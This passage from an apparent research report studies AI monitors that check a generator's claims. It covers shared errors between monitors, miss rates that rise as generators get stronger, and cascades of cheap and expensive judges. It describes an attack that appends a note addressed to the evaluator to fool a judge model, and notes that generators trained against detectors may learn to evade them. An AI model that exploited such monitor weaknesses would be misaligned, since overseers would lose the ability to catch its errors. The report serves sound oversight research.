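| Both | 12.1% | 30.6% | 1.9% |
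| Both, if their errors were independent | 3.3% | 39.9% | 0.6% |

Adding Jev to Astra lowers the error rate only from 2.1% to 1.9%, and it blocks another 4% of supported claims. Of the 28 unsupported claims that Astra missed, Jev missed 24. Some of this overlap may come from wrong labels, since two good monitors will both appear to fail on a mislabeled claim.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found even more overlap in errors when models graded essays, dialogue and chatbot replies against written criteria. They compared Jev with three inexpensive language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. On each of seven datasets with graded ratings, they took Jev's 12 most confident errors (84 in all) and checked how the three language models had answered. In 242 of 252 verdicts (96%), the language model gave the same wrong answer as Jev. If the errors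 were independent, about 50% would have matched.

They also ran the test with Decider, a model of the same kind from Perplexity. The language models repeated 86.5% of its most confident errors, compared with an expected 47.9%. Switching to each company's more expensive model changed the share of errors repeated slightly for Jev, to 94.8%, and somewhat more for Decider, to 79.8%.

However, an "error" here means a difference from the human rating, and many of the ratings were open to dispute. On datasets with several raters, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on items where the raters had disagreed. Judging whether an essay deserves a 3 or a 4 is also different from judging whether a claim is true. The figures are good evidence that the two kinds of model grade in similar ways, but weaker evidence that they miss the same falsehoods.

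### Objective, training data or model family

No study isolates the effect of the training objective on which errors a monitor misses. Jev and Astra come from different companies and differ in both training and form of output, so their disagreement on 75 claims can't be attributed to any one difference. TypeSafe doesn't disclose Jev's training data. Perplexity built Decider from a Qwen language model and trained it partly on labels from GPT-5.6 Sol, which is closely related to one of the judges in Rao and Callison-Burch's comparison. The shared errors could therefore come from shared data, and a discriminative model trained on different data might make different errors.

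A clean test would use one language model and one set of labelled answers. Researchers would train one copy of the model to rate each answer with a number and another to write out its check of the answer, then count how many of a generator's errors both copies miss. Lee and colleagues came close to this when they trained four kinds of verifier from the same 14-billion-parameter model, but their reported accuracies don't show whether the verifiers failed on the same solutions.

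The evidence is mixed on whether a monitor should come from a different model family than the generator. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Lu and colleagues in which verification across model families was particularly effective. Goel and colleagues found that judge models favor models similar to themselves. But Rao and Callison-Burch cite a study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 models, in which larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even across providers, so a monitor from another family may still share the generator's errors.

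In peer review, a larger panel of models may add little. Wei and colleagues had eight models from different families review 1,404 submissions to machine-learning conferences, according to Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #20* (2026). Together, the eight reviews still missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had noted. The panel agreed with independent human ratings about as well as 2.4 to 3 human reviewers would. These results measure agreement with people, who can also be wrong about a paper.

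On present evidence, changing the monitor's model family is more promising than changing its training objective, because at least some results support it. Changing the training data is also plausible. Better examples made source-checkers and probes much more accurate, though those experiments didn't measure whether their errors overlapped less with a generator's. The safest change is to give the monitor evidence that the generator lacked. A monitor that reads the current refund page can catch an outdated rule even if it shares the generator's belief. Such evidence is also the only way to check facts that neither model could have learned.

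### Hard questions and strong generators

Even with the same monitor, m and f change with the question and the generator. Zhou and colleagues measured this with 14 open models and GPT-4o, using each model both to answer questions and to check answers. The set of about 4,400 questions covered maths, general knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language. Every verifier wrote out its reasoning and then gave a verdict, without seeing the right answer.

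Stronger generators made errors that were much harder to catch. Improving the generator lowers its error rate e but raises the monitor's miss rate m, and the two effects can nearly cancel. Suppose a weak generator is wrong 30% of the time and the monitor misses 20% of its errors, while a strong one is wrong 10% of the time and the monitor misses 60%. In both cases, 6 of every 100 outputs are errors that get through. If the monitor also rejects 5% of correct outputs (f), the error rates among accepted outputs are 8.3% and 6.6%, a gap of 1.7 percentage points, down from 20 without the monitor.

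Similarly, when GPT-4o filtered the answers of two Gemma 2 models, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, the gap in accuracy between them shrank by 75.7%. An airline that pays for a better generator may therefore benefit less than it expects if it keeps its old monitor.

Zhou and colleagues defined a question's difficulty by how often the models answered it correctly. They found that verifiers recognized right answers less reliably on harder questions, which raises f, the share of right answers the monitor rejects. The verifiers' ability to reject wrong answers showed no clear trend. Right answers to hard questions are already scarce, so rejecting more of them increases the share of errors among the answers that pass. If a generator is wrong 80% of the time and the monitor misses 30% of its errors, raising f from 10% to 50% raises that share from 57% to 71%.

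Models that were better at solving problems were generally better at checking solutions too, but this depended on difficulty. On medium-difficulty problems, checking improved steadily with problem-solving ability. On easy problems, extra ability made little difference, and on hard ones the relationship was not linear. With strong generators, or on very easy or very hard problems, using GPT-4o as the checker sometimes improved results no more than using Qwen2.5-7B, because neither helped much.

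These models are well behind current ones, and all the verifiers were generative, so the study doesn't show whether a discriminative monitor would be affected in the same way. It is still a practical reason to measure m again whenever the generator changes.

The monitor's weaknesses can matter more once a generator is rewarded for exploiting them. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested an attack that adds a note addressed to the evaluator at the end of an answer. The attack succeeded against Jev 23.3% of the time when Jev chose between two answers and 4.9% of the time when it worked through a checklist. Jev, DReX-Max and Microsoft Decision-1 were also 13 to 22 percentage points less accurate when the worse answer was the more elaborate one. Training a generator against a detector can make the generator more honest or better at evading the detector, depending on the conditions. A value of m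 obtained before such training may not hold afterwards.

### Cascades

In a cascade, a cheap classifier checks every claim and an expensive judge sees only the doubtful ones. If the classifier gives a claim a probability p of being true, its confidence in its own verdict is the larger of p and 1 − p. Above some threshold, say 0.8, its verdict stands. Below it, the claim goes to the judge. If a share s of claims goes to the judge, the average cost per claim is about

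cost of classifier + s × cost of judge

A cascade nearly always saves money, but it can be more accurate than the judge alone only if the classifier is confident and correct on some claims the judge would get wrong. If both models are wrong about a claim, the cascade will be wrong too.

Do Rosario and Atef simulated this with Jev and Astra. They repeatedly chose the threshold using four fifths of the claims and applied it to the rest. The table compares the result with simpler options.

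| Method | Claims sent to Astra | Balanced accuracy | Unsupported claims missed | Cost per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | none | 73.3 | 23.2% | $0.05 |
| Cascade | 29.9% | 74.1 | 19.2% | $2.92 |
| Astra alone | all | 73.8 | 14.1% | $8.93 |
| Perfect routing | 20.2% | 82.9 | 12.1% | $1.60 |

The cascade cost about a third as much as Astra and had about the same balanced accuracy, but it missed more unsupported claims. The saving didn't depend on Jev's confidence. Sending 30.9% of claims to Astra at random cost $2.81 and scored 73.4, which is too close to the cascade's score to distinguish with 495 claims.

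Jev's confidence helped so little because it didn't predict Jev's mistakes very well. Jev's probability separated supported from unsupported claims with an AUROC of 0.87, but its confidence separated its right verdicts from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.72. Of the claims Jev scored around 0.05, people had marked 29% as supported. Perfect routing, which sends Astra exactly the claims Jev gets wrong, shows how much a better signal could add.

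Choosing the threshold on the same claims used to score the cascade would have raised its accuracy to 75.8 and lowered its apparent cost to $1.62. Neither improvement carried over to held-out claims, so results from any cascade tested on its own tuning data are suspect.

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result with a threshold fixed in advance. On 1,610 new pairs of answers, its cascade was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 alone and cost 41% as much. In a live test on two new kinds of work, the cascade matched GPT-6 exactly. Jev came within three points of GPT-6 where the text was enough to judge the answers, but it fell behind in maths, code and logic, where it was also less confident. That may be why routing by confidence worked better here than on claims with a source, where the hard cases are less distinctive. Routing worked less well on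 pairs designed to mislead by their style.

Rao and Callison-Burch found smaller benefits than Jev's low price might suggest. With the inexpensive language models as the second stage, cascades that started with Jev beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, even when the researchers used the correct answers to choose the threshold. With Decider first, the largest gain was 1.7 points, partly because Decider was already the best judge on most datasets.

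A system can also use agreement between two cheap monitors to decide which claims to send to a frontier model. In Hobbs and Hinson's GauntletScore, a claim passes without reaching the frontier model if two decision models both find it supported with high confidence. This rule settled 20% of the 29,320 test claims, and 98.7% of those verdicts were right, whereas approving every claim would have been right 78% of the time. The 74 unsupported claims that passed this way were about 1% of all the unsupported claims in the test.

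### What the overseer can do

An overseer who pairs a generator with a second copy of the same model gets written reasons with almost no extra setup. These reasons can be useful for flagging errors, since the copy may catch a slip in arithmetic or a sentence that contradicts the source. Giving the copy a veto is much riskier, because it will tend to pass any claim the generator represents as true, even a false one. A probe has the same limit by design, because it looks for lies, not honest mistakes.

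An overseer can use a discriminative classifier that reads the source to screen every reply and block those it flags, provided that the overseer sets the threshold using outputs from the generator being monitored. The classifier can also refer doubtful cases to people. When Do Rosario and Atef kept only Jev's most confident verdicts, it missed 2.1% of the unsupported claims among them, but those verdicts covered only 35% of all claims. An airline that handled the remaining replies by hand would need a large staff.

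When a generator produces several candidate answers, a scalar verifier can rank them without a threshold. But at least one candidate has to be correct, and the ranking will fail if the verifier gives its highest score to a wrong answer that the generator keeps repeating.

An overseer who wants reasons that a person can check needs either a judge that writes them out, preferably one from another model family, or a system that keeps its evidence. GauntletScore stores each model's answer about each part of a claim, so a reviewer can see which part failed. In a cascade, the overseer gets reasons only for the claims that reach the judge, and only if the judge is prompted to give them.

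Collecting more reasons from more models is a poor substitute for checking one reason. Newsroom America reports that in a study by Wei and colleagues, nine models decided whether to accept papers after reading reviews written by people or by other models. All nine went against the conference's actual decision on 5.8% of submissions when they read human reviews and on 11.2% when they read AI reviews. An overseer can check a reason such as "the rules page gives 14 days" by opening the page.
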